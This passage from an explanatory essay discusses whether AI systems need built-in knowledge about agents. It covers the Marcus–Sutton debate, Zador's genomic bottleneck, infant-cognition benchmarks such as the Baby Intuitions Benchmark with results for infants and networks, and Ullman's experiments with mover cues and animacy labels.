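Chicks' preference for changes of speed fades within three days, even in the dark, which gives them some protection against priors that outlast their usefulness. The second learner could likewise discard its 20 imaginary objects once it had seen enough real ones. Periods of learning can also end. On the podcast Brain Inspired, the psychologist Justin Wood suggested that it may be important for an animal to learn something, stop learning it, and build the next stage on it. He said that machine learning hardly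 ever does this.

### Two lessons from the Go programs

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play the board game Go at a superhuman level by playing against itself. DeepMind said that it had started "tabula rasa", as a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, disputes this. He treats cognition as a function of four things:

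cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a is the learner's innate algorithms, r is its innate formats for representing things, k is its innate knowledge, and e is its experience. A true blank slate would have no innate formats or knowledge and hardly any innate algorithms.

AlphaGo Zero had a good deal of all three. Its programmers supplied the board, the rules, and tree search, which works through possible moves and replies. They also used convolution, which applies the same pattern detectors everywhere on the board, so the program can recognise a pattern in one corner after learning it in another. They built in the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the value of a Go position. They left this out of the chess version because chess pawns move in only one direction.

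Marcus infers that the program owed its success partly to this structure. His evidence is DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games, which had no tree search and did not start with the rules. He guesses that DeepMind tried that program on Go and that it failed. His argument that DeepMind removed less human knowledge than it claimed is better supported. He concedes that his case for building in innate knowledge is weaker, because nobody had systematically searched for the kinds that help across many problems.

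Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same game. For years researchers built human understanding of Go into their programs to reduce the need for search. Once computers could search on a large scale and learn from self-play, that work proved useless or worse. Sutton finds the same pattern in chess, where massive search beat the world champion in 1997, and in speech recognition, where statistical methods overtook programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Each time, built-in knowledge helped at first, progress levelled off, and a more general method did better as computation became cheaper. He therefore wants designers to leave out simple ideas about things like objects and multiple agents, and to build in only the methods that can discover them.

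The two learners in the windy yard explain part of this pattern. After 1,000 objects their estimates are 0.21 and 0.20, so the prior hardly matters any more. If data are plentiful, the work that went into a soft prior is wasted, but a soft prior would not make progress level off. Built-in knowledge has that effect only if it is hard, like the rule that keeps the third learner's estimate from going below one half, or if it complicates the program so much that extra computation can't help, which Sutton says often happens. His cases are therefore stronger evidence against fixed, hand-written knowledge than against an early bias in attention that later data can outweigh.

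Computer vision is an awkward case for Sutton. He says modern networks use only convolution and certain kinds of invariance, and perform much better than older systems that looked for edges. But convolution builds in a symmetry, because it treats an object the same way wherever it appears in the picture, and symmetries are among the things he wants to leave out. Marcus points out that Yann LeCun, whose most famous work is on convolution, wrote in 1989 that networks generalise better as designers build in more knowledge. By 2017 LeCun had changed his view. In a debate that year, Marcus proposed ten things a machine might need from the start, and LeCun said none of them had to be innate.

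Marcus and Sutton disagree partly about how to classify tree search. Sutton counts search as a general method, while Marcus counts it as innate structure, more specific to games than anything people are born with. Later work partly fits both views. *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model* (2020), which Long cites, describes a DeepMind program that learned how each game worked without being given the rules but still used tree search.

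None of this directly tests whether a category of agents helps. Marcus's list included objects, obstacles, causality and cost-benefit analysis, and he only later suggested that it should perhaps have included inferring other people's intentions. Tree search in Go assumes that the opponent is trying to win, which is one narrow expectation about an agent. But a program can't learn from Go whether something is an agent, because the rules specify that before the game starts.

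In an email that Marcus quotes, Spelke doubts that there are many more core systems than the six she proposes, because each extra system makes it harder for an infant to work out which one to use. Margolis and Laurence think that six is too few, and that the poverty of the stimulus is a reason to expect more innate structure. Like Spelke's infant, a machine with separate components for objects and agents would have to choose which one to use for a rolling ball or a robot vacuum cleaner, and a wrong choice would lead to the wrong expectations.

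### General faculties instead of categories

Buckner (2023), in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, thinks Marcus's formula makes empiricism too easy to refute. Locke and Hume, usually associated with the blank slate, had much richer theories of the mind than the formula allows. Buckner defends a "moderate empiricism", in which the mind needs no innate theories or concepts but can start with considerable general-purpose equipment. The notes to his interview in Brain Inspired's *BI 142 Cameron Buckner* (2022) call this equipment "domain-general faculties" and describe the hope of building systems with the right handful of them.

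Attention is one such faculty. A machine with a general ability to attend could learn that faces are worth watching without a built-in preference for them. A chapter of Buckner's book draws on the philosopher Sophie de Grouchy to explain how artificial agents might develop social cognition. On this approach, a designer would build in the means of learning about other agents and let the machine form the category itself.

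Buckner suggests settling the argument with a contest. Engineers would program some machines with innate abstract knowledge, give other, "empiricist" machines only general abilities to learn such knowledge from the senses, and compare the two groups on a range of important tasks. He thinks the contest would be unfair if the empiricist machines had to start with as little built in as Marcus's formula requires.

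Nativists and empiricists may find it hard to agree on who has won, because they draw the line between their views in different places. Buckner counts biases in attention among the things that even behaviourists had to assume, and thinks they involve no innate knowledge. Margolis and Laurence expect to find such biases if nativism is right. Long calls any system nativist if it starts with features specific to particular subjects. A machine that started with only a preference for face-like patterns would be nativist on Long's definition but could be empiricist on Buckner's, so both sides could claim its success.

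Comparing the grades of structure directly would be more informative. The comparison would use one machine with no special treatment of agents, one with a bias in attention, one with a ready-made category and one with expectations about how agents behave. All four would need the same data and computing power. Their ranking might still change with the setting and the amount of data. For example, the learner that starts from Beta(18, 2) is ahead after three objects where most things have goals, far behind after ten in the windy yard, and nearly level after a thousand.

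### What fits in a genome

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that animals rely much more on inborn structure than many AI researchers suppose, but that most of this structure has to be general. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019) compares the size of the human genome with that of a complete wiring plan for the brain. The genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four possible letters and so carries 2 bits, which gives a total of about 6 × 10⁹ bits, or less than a gigabyte.

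The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, which makes 10¹⁴ connections. To pick out the neuron at the far end of a connection takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits:

37 × 10¹⁴ = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

Even if the human genome encoded nothing else, it would be about 600,000 times too small to specify every connection in the brain. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so its genome can specify them all. A mammal's genome has to contain rules for growing a brain instead. Zador calls this limit the "genomic bottleneck".

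He thinks the bottleneck may be useful, and explains why with a number puzzle. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But a more complicated formula also fits all four numbers:

2n + (4/3)(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)

The formula gives 42 for n = 5. A learner that can use any formula of this kind has no reason to prefer 10, while a learner restricted to straight lines gets 10. In general, a more flexible learner needs more data to avoid fitting accidental patterns. A small genome cannot record every detail of the ancestors' surroundings, so it is more likely to keep what was true in most of those surroundings. Zador notes that one lungfish has a genome 40 times the size of ours, which suggests that ours could have been larger if that had been an advantage.

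Newly hatched chicks fit this account well, since they seem to inherit a rough idea of what to approach but no image of their mother. The calculation rules out a detailed inborn catalogue of what agents look like, but we can't tell from the size of the genome whether the inheritance is a bias in attention, a category or an expectation. "Things that start moving by themselves have goals" is a short rule, and an animal that can already detect movement and represent goals might need very few extra instructions to apply it. In Zador's own example, innate wiring for faces lets each animal learn particular faces quickly. He supports this with the preferences of monkeys raised without seeing faces, but the two laboratories that raised such monkeys disagree about those preferences.

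Zador also questions the comparison between training a network and raising a child. He describes a system that learned to answer questions about pictures from more than ten million labelled examples. A child who got one answer every second, day and night, would need nearly four months to hear that many. In animals, evolution shapes the brain's starting structure over generations, and learning adjusts it within a lifetime. Training a network usually has to do both jobs, so Zador says "supervised evolution" would be about as good a name for it as "supervised learning".

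An outer process could find priors without anyone writing them by hand. It would try many starting structures and keep those that learn quickly, while an inner process trained each one. Alan Turing proposed something similar in 1950, with an experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. Zador adds that the outer process should pass on compact wiring rules, because the usual method of copying most of a trained network's connections does not limit how much information is transferred.

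Long considers evolution a strong argument against the need for built-in knowledge, because natural selection started without any concept of an agent and still produced people who have one. Marcus rejects the related idea that evolution is just slow learning, because a definition of learning that broad would cover the formation of rocks. In *5 myths about learning and innateness*, he complains that someone told him the structure of the hand was learned. The two positions are compatible, since Long argues that nobody has to put the knowledge in by hand, and Marcus argues that an individual animal still starts life with it. Copying evolution would also take a lot of resources, since by Zador's account it drew on the lives of quadrillions of animals.

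### What machines can show about human minds

If a machine with no built-in category of agents learned to tell agents from objects as well as a child does, that would be good evidence that children learn the distinction too, but only if the machine had learned from similar experience. Machines usually have far more data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Innateness and Language* estimates that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, while recent language models train on tens of trillions of tokens, which are words or parts of words. At 7 million words a year, a child would need more than a million years to hear ten trillion words. Human nativists claim that a child's experience is too limited for general-purpose learning, and that claim is consistent with a machine succeeding with far more experience.

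The same difference weakens the inference from humans to machines. Long argues that nativists about AI have borrowed the poverty of the stimulus argument from the debate about children, although the input many machines learn from isn't poor.

The kind of data also matters. Long notes that a language model receives its text already divided into tokens, whereas a child has to find the words in a stream of sound. Text also marks agents, in phrases such as "the dog wanted to go out".

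If the machine fails, that doesn't show that children need an inborn category. The machine might have the wrong architecture or training task, or too little data, and it lacks an infant's experience of having people respond to its cries. Failures may also be temporary. In 2020 Marcus argued that the language model GPT-2 showed the limits of scaling up empiricist systems, and noted that it lacked the tree structures that linguists use to analyse sentences. Its successors became far more capable with more data and computation. Long observes that one of them, GPT-3, has much less built in than a nativist might have predicted.

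A machine's success can still be evidence against one kind of nativist argument. Marcus cites Spelke's view that it is hard to see how knowledge of something as abstract as objects could come from learning by association. If a general-purpose learner acquires such knowledge from any data at all, nativists can no longer argue that this kind of learning could never produce it, only that it could not do so from the data a baby gets.

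To test that narrower claim, researchers have to give the machine the same data the animal gets. Wood's laboratory compares how chicks develop in controlled-rearing experiments with how artificial agents develop. If an agent with no bias towards animate things learned what a chick knows from the same sights, general learning could be enough, though the chick's own knowledge could still be inborn. Each reasonable learner that failed on the same data would strengthen the case for inborn structure.

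## Infant tests given to machines

Researchers have already run a small version of the contest that Buckner suggests. They gave the same tests to infants, to a program with a built-in model of agents, and to neural networks that had to learn about agents from films.

### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues published the tests in 2021 in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*. The films show a square grid from above, with a coloured shape (the agent) moving towards other shapes. The shapes have no eyes or limbs, so the only evidence of a goal is the agent's movement. Adults readily see goals in such films. For example, viewers of a 1944 cartoon by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel see a large triangle as chasing a small triangle and a circle.

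Each test begins with eight familiarisation films in which the agent behaves consistently. A ninth film then has either an expected or an unexpected ending. As in Woodward's experiment, the unexpected ending usually looks more like the earlier films, so an observer that noticed only appearances would tend to get the answer wrong. There are six tasks:

| Task | Familiarisation films | Expected ending | Unexpected ending |
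|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | An agent always goes to the same one of two objects | The objects have swapped places, and the agent goes to its usual object | The agent goes to its usual place, where the other object now is |
| Multi-agent | As above, but the objects' places vary | A new agent goes to the other object | The first agent goes to the other object |
| Inaccessible goal | As above | Walls surround the usual object, and the agent goes to the other one | The agent goes to the other object although it could reach both |
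| Efficient agent | An agent takes the shortest path round a barrier | The barrier has gone or moved, and the agent takes the new shortest path | The agent takes a needlessly long path |
| Inefficient agent | One agent takes short paths round barriers, and another takes the same paths with nothing in its way | The inefficient agent takes a long path | The efficient agent takes a long path |
| Instrumental action | An agent uses a key to remove a barrier, then goes to its object | Nothing blocks the object, and the agent goes straight to it | The agent fetches the key anyway |

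Before the test, a network can train on 28,000 other episodes, all with expected endings. Each kind of training episode covers only part of what the tests require. In one kind, an agent crosses the grid to a single object. In another, an agent repeatedly chooses the same one of two objects right beside it. To pass the goal-directed task, a network has to combine the two and predict that the agent will cross the grid to the object it prefers.

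### One trial, step by step

Suppose the agent is a blue circle that can go to a star on its left or a square on its right. A trial of the goal-directed task then works like this:

1. In eight films, the circle goes left to the star.
2. The network turns these films into a list of numbers that summarises how this agent behaves.
3. The star and the square swap places. At each step of the test film, the network uses its summary and the current picture to predict the circle's next move. Some networks predict the whole next picture instead.
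4. A program measures how far each prediction is from what happens next in the film.
5. The largest error in the film becomes the network's surprise score.
6. The program compares the scores for the two endings. The network passes if its score is higher when the circle goes to the square.

For example, the errors might be 0.02, 0.05 and 0.03 when the circle goes to the star, and 0.02, 0.40 and 0.10 when it goes to the square. The surprise scores are then 0.05 and 0.40, so the network passes. A network that had learned "this agent goes left" would fail, because it would make its large error when the circle went right to the star.

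A network that guessed would pass half the time, so a result well below 50 per cent means the network has learned something that leads it to the wrong answer.

### Infants and networks on the same films

*Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) showed the films to 11-month-olds over Zoom. The first experiment, with 26 infants, used only the goal-directed and efficient-agent tasks. The second used all six tasks and had 288 test sessions from 58 infants, with 47 to 49 sessions for each task.

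In both experiments, infants looked longer when the agent went to the other object and when a previously efficient agent took a needlessly long path. The result for the agent's choice of object was barely statistically significant both times, but the second experiment was a preregistered repeat of the first. The infants evidently didn't need faces, hands or a familiar point of view to form these two expectations.

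The infants showed no clear success on the other four tasks. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the films themselves may be partly responsible. In the multi-agent task, a new agent appeared only in the expected ending, and infants may have looked at it because it was new. In the inaccessible-goal task, the walls may have made the grid look like a different place. In the instrumental task, infants had never handled anything like the key and may not have understood what it did. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results.

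In the infants' version of the inefficient-agent task, an agent that had always been inefficient took either a short path or a long one. Infants looked slightly longer at the long path, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Because this result did not differ significantly from the result for efficient agents, Stojnić and colleagues infer that infants expect efficiency even from an agent that has been inefficient. This inference is weak, since a real difference between the two tasks could have gone undetected. It also fits poorly with the control films of Gergely and colleagues, in which infants who had seen pointless jumps did not look longer at another one.

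Stojnić and colleagues tested three neural networks from the original benchmark on the same films. Two predicted the agent's next move and the third predicted the next frame. All three had learned to predict efficient paths, and on the full benchmark each passed at least 92 per cent of the efficient-agent tests.

The networks did much worse on the goal-directed task. One of those that predicted moves passed only 26 per cent of these tests, because it treated the place the agent usually went as the agent's goal. The other two passed about 48 per cent. They mostly ignored the agent's earlier choices and predicted, in about 70 per cent of trials, that it would go to the nearer object. The training episodes showed many agents with a consistent preference, but always with both objects close by.

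So the networks learned one of the two expectations that infants clearly showed. Stojnić and colleagues also measured how far each network's pattern of surprise was from the infants' pattern across all six tasks, and found distances from 0.30 to 0.49. An imaginary observer that always found both endings equally surprising was closer to the infants, at 0.14. This is partly because the infants looked almost equally long at both endings on several tasks, so the measure favours an observer that expects neither ending more than the other.

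### A built-in model of agents

Inverse planning assumes that an agent was planning sensibly and works back from what it did to the goal that would explain it. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, built a program that does this. Its central assumption is that an agent is more likely to make a move if the move leaves it with a cheap route to its goal:

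probability of a move, given a goal ∝ exp(−β × total cost of reaching the goal if the agent makes that move)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". A step to a neighbouring square counts as 1 and a diagonal step as √2. The number β measures the agent's efficiency. If β is 0, the agent moves at random, and as β rises it keeps more strictly to the route with the lowest total.

The blue circle might be in a corridor, with the star five steps to its left and the square five steps to its right. If its goal is the star, stepping left makes the whole trip 5 steps and stepping right makes it 7, because the circle would have to come back. With β at 0.8, a circle that wants the star steps left about 83 per cent of the time, and one that wants the square does so about 17 per cent of the time. One step to the left therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the star by about 5. If both goals were equally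 likely at first, three steps to the left make the star about 99 per cent likely. With β at 0.2, the same three steps make it only 77 per cent likely, because a careless agent's movements are weaker evidence of what it wants.

The program also learns what each agent prefers. It starts with the same flat prior as the first learner in the windy yard, so after the circle has gone to the star in all eight films, the program estimates the chance that the circle will choose the star again as (1 + 8) ÷ (2 + 8), or 90 per cent. If the circle then takes three steps towards the square, this estimate falls to about 7 per cent, whereas if it goes to the star, the estimate can rise by at most 10 points. The size of the change is one of the program's measures of surprise.

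A second measure is how much the program has to revise its estimate of the agent's efficiency, and a third is how poorly the whole model explains what happened. The program converts each measure into a plausibility between 0 and 1 and multiplies the three, so an ending that is very surprising on any one measure gets a low overall plausibility.

Other parts of the program deal with particular tasks. For each new agent, the program resets all possible goals to equal probability. If walls surround an object, the program rules it out as a goal and divides its probability among the rest. The program also contains the rule that the key removes the barrier.

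Built-in models had a similar lead on another benchmark, *AGENT* (2021), by Tianmin Shu and colleagues. Its four kinds of test cover preferences, efficiency, hidden obstacles, and whether a reward is worth the effort. The researchers checked the answers against adults' ratings. An inverse-planning program outscored a neural network in nearly every condition, especially when the test differed most from the training. But the program needed an accurate three-dimensional description of the scene and a built-in model of physics, which a robot in a real kitchen would not have.

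### Built-in and learned models, task by task

Two later networks did better than those of 2021. *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants and Video Transformers* (Hein and Diepold, 2023) used a video transformer, a network that learns which parts of its input are relevant to one another. To save computing power, it processes only the three patches of each picture that have changed most. *Neural Reasoning about Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2024) used a graph-based network. Its input lists the type, colour, shape and position of each thing on the grid, and the spatial relations between these things.

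The table gives the percentage of tests each system passed. Both networks' figures use the largest error as the surprise score.

| Task | Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (built-in model) | Hein and Diepold (video transformer) | Bortoletto and colleagues (graph network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | 99.7 | 80.8 | 48.5 |
| Multi-agent | 99.2 | 49.2 | 74.9 |
| Inaccessible goal | 99.7 | 85.5 | 85.8 |
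| Efficient agent: long path copies the earlier one | 94.9 | 97.5 | 98.1 |
| Efficient agent: both paths take equal time | 97.2 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Inefficient agent | 96.6 | 34.1 | 85.7 |
| Instrumental: no barrier | 98.8 | 97.9 | 78.4 |
| Instrumental: barrier not in the way | 97.0 | 91.9 | 52.4 |
| Instrumental: barrier sometimes in the way | 99.7 | 64.2 | 83.5 |

Only the built-in model does well on every row, though both networks score slightly higher than it does on efficient agents. Each network scores near or below chance on at least two rows, and these rows are mostly different for the two networks.

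Some of the passes are also less impressive than they look. Hein and Diepold found that their network did almost as well after one familiarisation film as after eight, so it was learning little about the agent from the later films. In about 47 per cent of instrumental tests, it at least partly predicted that the agent's first step would land on the key, even though the key was usually far away. In training, the key had always been next to the agent. The network also often predicted that the barrier would vanish when no agent had used the key, apparently because barriers had always disappeared by the end of the training films.

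A failing score can also mislead. The video transformer's 34 per cent for inefficient agents means its surprise score was usually higher when an inefficient agent took another long path than when an efficient agent took one. This counts as wrong on the benchmark, but Hein and Diepold point out that it is closer to what the infants did, if infants do expect efficiency from every agent.

These systems roughly match some of the grades of built-in structure. The graph network has a ready-made category, because its input labels one shape as the agent, but it has to learn what agents do. Its 48.5 per cent on the goal-directed task suggests that a label alone doesn't produce the expectation that an agent will keep pursuing the same object. The comparison with the video transformer is loose, because that model's designers trained it to predict the agent's position, which also indicated which shape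 to follow. The agent is nearly the only thing that moves in these films, so the benchmark tests expectations about agents much better than it tests the ability to pick them out.

These networks date from 2021 to 2024 and are now outdated. The video transformer had about 772,000 parameters, which is tiny by the standards of 2026. Within that period, better architectures trained on the same episodes raised the top network score on the goal-directed task from 48 to about 81 per cent, so the failures of 2021 were due to the particular networks tested. Researchers have since given a test like Woodward's to much larger models that handle images and text.

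### Eight social tasks

Li, Yasuda and colleagues (2024), in *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention*, added eight tasks in the same style and twelve new kinds of training episode. They tested a transformer trained without labels to predict the next picture.

Two of the tasks test whether a machine can pick out agents. In each, eight films show a shape moving to the same one of two objects. The shape starts moving by itself in one task, and in the other it moves only after a rotating spinner hits it. The objects then swap places, and a grey square hides how the shape starts moving. A shape that moved by itself before should go to the same object in its new place. There is no reason to expect a shape pushed by the spinner to follow the object, and the benchmark counts a return to the old place as the more likely ending. The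 network passed 41 per cent of the tests with the self-moving shape and 54 per cent of those with the pushed one, so there is no sign that it used the difference.

The belief tasks gave the most lopsided result. An agent always looks for an object in the room where it last saw the object. A second agent then moves the object to another room. The first agent should look in the new room if it watched the move and in the old room if it was away. The network nearly always predicted that the agent would go to the object's actual location, so it passed 97.5 per cent of the tests in which the agent had watched and 2.4 per cent of those in which it had not.

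In the tasks about helping, an agent should approach another that removed a barrier for it, or avoid one that put a barrier in its way. The network scored about 60 per cent on these. In the last two tasks, an agent should copy the movements of a companion it has approached before, unless the movement could equally be a way to reach an object. The network scored 39 and 50 per cent on these.

Researchers know less about how infants would respond to some of these tasks than to the original ones. Li and colleagues base the helping tasks on experiments like the hill-climber one, which a recent joint effort by many laboratories failed to replicate, and part of the copying tasks on unpublished research. A machine that gives the wrong answer on these tasks, according to the benchmark, might still be responding as infants would.

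### Whether the built-in model has an unfair advantage

Li and colleagues object that inverse-planning programs do well on tests "built with similar priors as the models". The benchmark's designers assumed that agents move efficiently, keep their preferences, differ from one another and give up on goals they can't reach. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote the same assumptions into their program. Its near-perfect scores might mean only that it applies these assumptions correctly.

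The program also had the advantage of reading the shapes' positions from a data file, while the video transformer had to work from pictures. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tuned the program's plausibility ratings on 220 artificial episodes that resembled the test and included implausible endings, which the networks never saw in training. Bortoletto and colleagues left the program out of their comparison for this reason. The data file may matter less than it seems, since a version of the program that extracted the positions from three-dimensional scenes did about as well on a related set of tests.

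The main reply is that infants may have the same advantage. Gandhi and colleagues say that infants may come to the laboratory already knowing about agents. They also say they never meant to limit machines to the training episodes. Infants probably need only eight short films to apply what they know to moving shapes, while the networks had thousands. If the aim is to match an 11-month-old, a program that starts with some knowledge of agents is a fairer stand-in than a network that starts with none.

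That is a good reason to let the program compete, whether infants learned what they know or were born with it. But the program's success is weak evidence that infants reason the same way, because it also passes nearly all the tests in the four tasks where infants showed no clear success. Either the infants had the knowledge and the films kept them from using it, or the program contains knowledge that 11-month-olds lack.

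The objection has more force if such a model is to be built into a machine for use outside the benchmark. Every agent in the benchmark has a goal, so nothing like the windy yard comes up. The program can revise its prior about efficiency only within limits, since it considers five values of β between 0.2 and 0.8 and can never conclude that something moves at random. It cannot revise its assumption that the agent has a goal at all. If Li and colleagues' pushed shape went to the same object eight times, the program would infer that the shape preferred that object, because it has no other way to explain the movement. A designer could add "something is pushing it" to the possible explanations, but would have to think of pushing, wind and slopes in advance.

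## Training experiments with simple built-in cues

The program that scored highest on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark starts with a detailed model of agents. A designer could build in much less, such as a sensitivity to one kind of event, and let the machine learn the rest, much as a chick starts with a crude bias and learns more through imprinting.

### Finding hands by what they move

Knowing where people's hands are makes it easier to follow what they are doing. But hands are hard for a machine to find in a picture, because they rarely stand out and they look quite different when they point, grip a cup or lie flat. Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012), in *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*, built a program that learned to find hands in video without anyone marking them first.

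The program has a built-in sensitivity to "mover" events, in which something moving touches something still and makes it move or change. It can detect these events without recognising any objects. It divides the picture into cells of 30 by 30 pixels and looks for this sequence in each cell:

1. The cell stays the same for at least two seconds.
2. Movement flows into the cell, and within a second it flows out again.
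3. The cell stays the same for another two seconds.
4. The cell now looks different from how it looked at the start.

When a hand takes a cup from a table, the cell that showed the cup goes through all four steps. If the hand only waves in front of the cup, or a ball rolls past it, the cell looks the same afterwards, so neither counts as a mover event.

At each mover event, the program cut out a patch of the picture and labelled it a hand. It used 2,500 of these patches, and 2,500 nearby patches labelled as other things, to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort pictures into classes. Only about 65 per cent of the patches labelled as hands showed hands. The rest probably had little in common with each other, so the classifier could still learn to recognise hands.

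At first the program found only about 2 per cent of the hands in the videos, but 97 per cent of the things it identified as hands were hands. Most of the hands it found were grasping something, because hands grasp objects in mover events.

The program then learned to find hands in more positions in two ways. It tracked each hand for up to two seconds, which gave it pictures of the same hand in other positions. It also learned how a hand connects to a face through the arm and shoulder, so it could find an unfamiliar-looking hand on a person in a familiar pose. Pictures of that hand then helped it find hands in new poses. After three rounds of this, it did almost as well as a version trained on images in which people had marked the hands.

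### The same learner without the cue

To measure how much the mover cue contributed, Ullman and colleagues tried other ways of choosing the 2,500 patches:

| How the program chose patches | Patches that showed hands |
|---|---|
| Parts of the picture that stand out | 0.5% |
| Parts likely to contain an object | 0.2% |
| Parts typical of pictures of people | 1.8% |
| Parts with the most movement | 16.8% |
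| Mover events | 64.7% |

They then trained the same kind of classifier on the patches with the most movement and on the patches from mover events. When each classifier found 2 per cent of the hands, 91 per cent of the identifications were correct with the mover cue and 27 per cent with movement alone.

The choice of videos may have exaggerated the difference. Half of the patches with the most movement came from a video that showed people only walking about and contained no mover events. But even if none of those patches had shown hands, only about 34 per cent of the patches from the other video would have shown them, still about half the figure for mover events.

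A more serious limitation is that people's hands moved nearly everything that moved in these videos, apart from a few things such as rolling balls. In a house with a dog and a draughty door, the program would also have collected pictures of noses, paws and doors. With enough of these pictures, the classifier might have learned to identify noses, paws and doors as hands.

Besides the mover cue, the program also had a built-in face detector, the ability to track moving things, and a method for linking parts of the body. Ullman and colleagues cite evidence that infants can detect faces before they learn to follow someone's gaze. They leave open whether infants are born sensitive to mover events or acquire this sensitivity early from something simpler. The experiment therefore shows that adding one simple cue can make a large difference to a learner that already has several others.

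In the terms used to describe infant learning, the mover cue is a bias in attention. It selects what the program learns from, but includes no assumption that the thing causing the movement is alive or has a goal. The program learns the category "hand", which is much narrower than "agent".

Ullman and colleagues predict that infants who often saw an artificial device move things would come to expect of it what they expect of hands. If they are right, the infants in Woodward's study may have failed to attribute goals to a mechanical claw because they had never seen claws move things.

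### Learning where people are looking

The program can use the same events to learn to tell where someone is looking. People usually look at an object just before they pick it up, so when a mover event begins, the program finds the person's face and stores a picture of it with the direction from the face to the event. To estimate where a new face is looking, it finds the ten most similar faces in its memory and averages their stored directions, giving more weight to the closest matches.

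Ullman and colleagues used eight videos, each showing a different person moving objects around a table. They trained the program on seven videos and tested it on the eighth, and repeated this until they had tested it on all eight people. Its accuracy came close to that of two adults who judged the same pictures of faces.

The test was easier than following someone's gaze in daily life. The researchers left out 80 of 887 pictures because the program could not find the face or because both adults were wrong by more than 30 degrees. The program also estimated only the direction within the flat picture, so it could not distinguish looking at a near object from looking at a far one behind it.

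Still, a single cue gave the program two abilities that look unrelated. An infant with the same cue would not need a separate inborn ability to read gaze, though it would need to be able to find faces.

### A network with a label for animacy

In *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, Treger and Ullman (2025) tested the effect of giving a network a category instead of a bias in attention. They based their task on Woodward's reaching experiment, but used simple scenes made of icons. For example, a girl at the bottom of the picture goes to a cake on the left and ignores a bag on the right. The cake and the bag then swap places, and the network has to predict which way she will go.

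Treger and Ullman made animate actors follow the object and inanimate actors repeat their earlier path. The girl therefore goes right, to the cake, while a suitcase in her place would go left, to the bag. Half the examples had animate actors, so a network that treated every actor alike would be right about half the time.

Treger and Ullman compared two networks that each turned pictures into short lists, such as "cake, bag, girl", and used the lists to predict the actor's next move. The only difference was that one network's lists also labeled the type of actor, as in "cake, bag, animate girl". Both networks contained parts already trained on ordinary language, which might have given them information about girls and suitcases. But the results were similar when the researchers replaced the words with strings of zeros and ones, and both networks did no better than chance before training.

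The first experiment tested the networks on new objects but with the same actors as in training, so the unlabelled network could have learned how each actor behaved. With 320 training examples, the labelled network reached perfect accuracy after 100 passes through the data, while the unlabelled network was about 80 per cent accurate after 1,000.

Further experiments used longer sequences, which first showed how an actor behaved with one pair of objects and then introduced another pair. In principle, a network could tell from this single demonstration whether a new actor followed objects or repeated its path. Treger and Ullman trained both networks on familiar actors and then gave them 640 more examples of a harder task. The main results were:

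| Test | With the label | Without the label |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar actors, 320 examples | 100% | about 80% |
| Familiar actors, 1,280 examples | 100% | 87% |
| New actors | 100% | 65% |
| Familiar actors, scene flipped | nearly 100% | 68% |
| New actors, scene flipped | nearly 100% | about 63% |

The unlabelled network did especially badly with new actors, where it could not rely on what it had learned about individual actors in training. It evidently made little use of the demonstration. The labelled network could apply the same rule to a new actor straight away, which is one of the main advantages of having a category.

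### Learning animacy as a separate step

A machine in the world would not receive a label with everything it saw. In their third experiment, Treger and Ullman therefore added two pictures to the start of each sequence, showing the actor either moving by itself or staying still, so that both networks could infer whether it was animate.

One network first learned to sort actors into animate and inanimate from these pictures, and needed only 320 examples to do so perfectly. It then used its classifications in the prediction task and was nearly perfectly accurate with 640 examples. The other network received the whole sequence at once and learned only to predict the final move. It was right about 60 per cent of the time with 640 examples, 74 per cent with 1,280, and 85 per cent with the largest dataset, which was at least four times the size of the smallest.

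This experiment is closer to what an infant might do, because the first network learned the category from visual information. But only the first network was given correct answers about animacy, one for each of its 320 sorting examples. To test whether the benefit comes from learning animacy first, Treger and Ullman could give a third network all the same answers but train it on both tasks at once. If it did as well as the first, the benefit would come from the extra answers rather than from learning in two steps.

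Treger and Ullman suggest two reasons why early concepts help. Useful concepts can be hard to discover, so a learner that already has them saves time. A difficult task may also be easier to learn when split into simpler parts. Neither reason is specific to animacy. A network that had to predict the weight of objects might also benefit from first learning to tell metal from wood.

### How much depends on a perfect label

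The task made the label unusually useful, because an actor's animacy completely determined which rule it followed. If the objects changed places in every sequence, as they do in the paper's example, a network could get a perfect score in the first experiment without using the objects at all. It could use an even simpler rule, predicting that an animate actor will go to the opposite side from before and an inanimate actor to the same side. A perfect score would then not show that the network had learned anything about goals.

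In an even easier experiment, all the actors were animate and each always preferred one object. One network received a description such as "girl with goal cake" and only had to learn to choose the side with the named object. It reached perfect accuracy, while the network without the description reached about 82 per cent. The labelled network could also choose the correct side for new actors straight away, but it did not have to discover their goals because the descriptions stated them.

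The researchers never tested the effect of wrong labels. A network that always trusted the label would make a wrong prediction whenever the label was wrong. In the first experiment with 1,280 examples, the network without labels was right 87 per cent of the time, so always trusting the label would do more harm than good if the label was wrong more than about 13 per cent of the time. A network trained with some wrong labels might learn to trust them less, but it would also lose some of their benefit.

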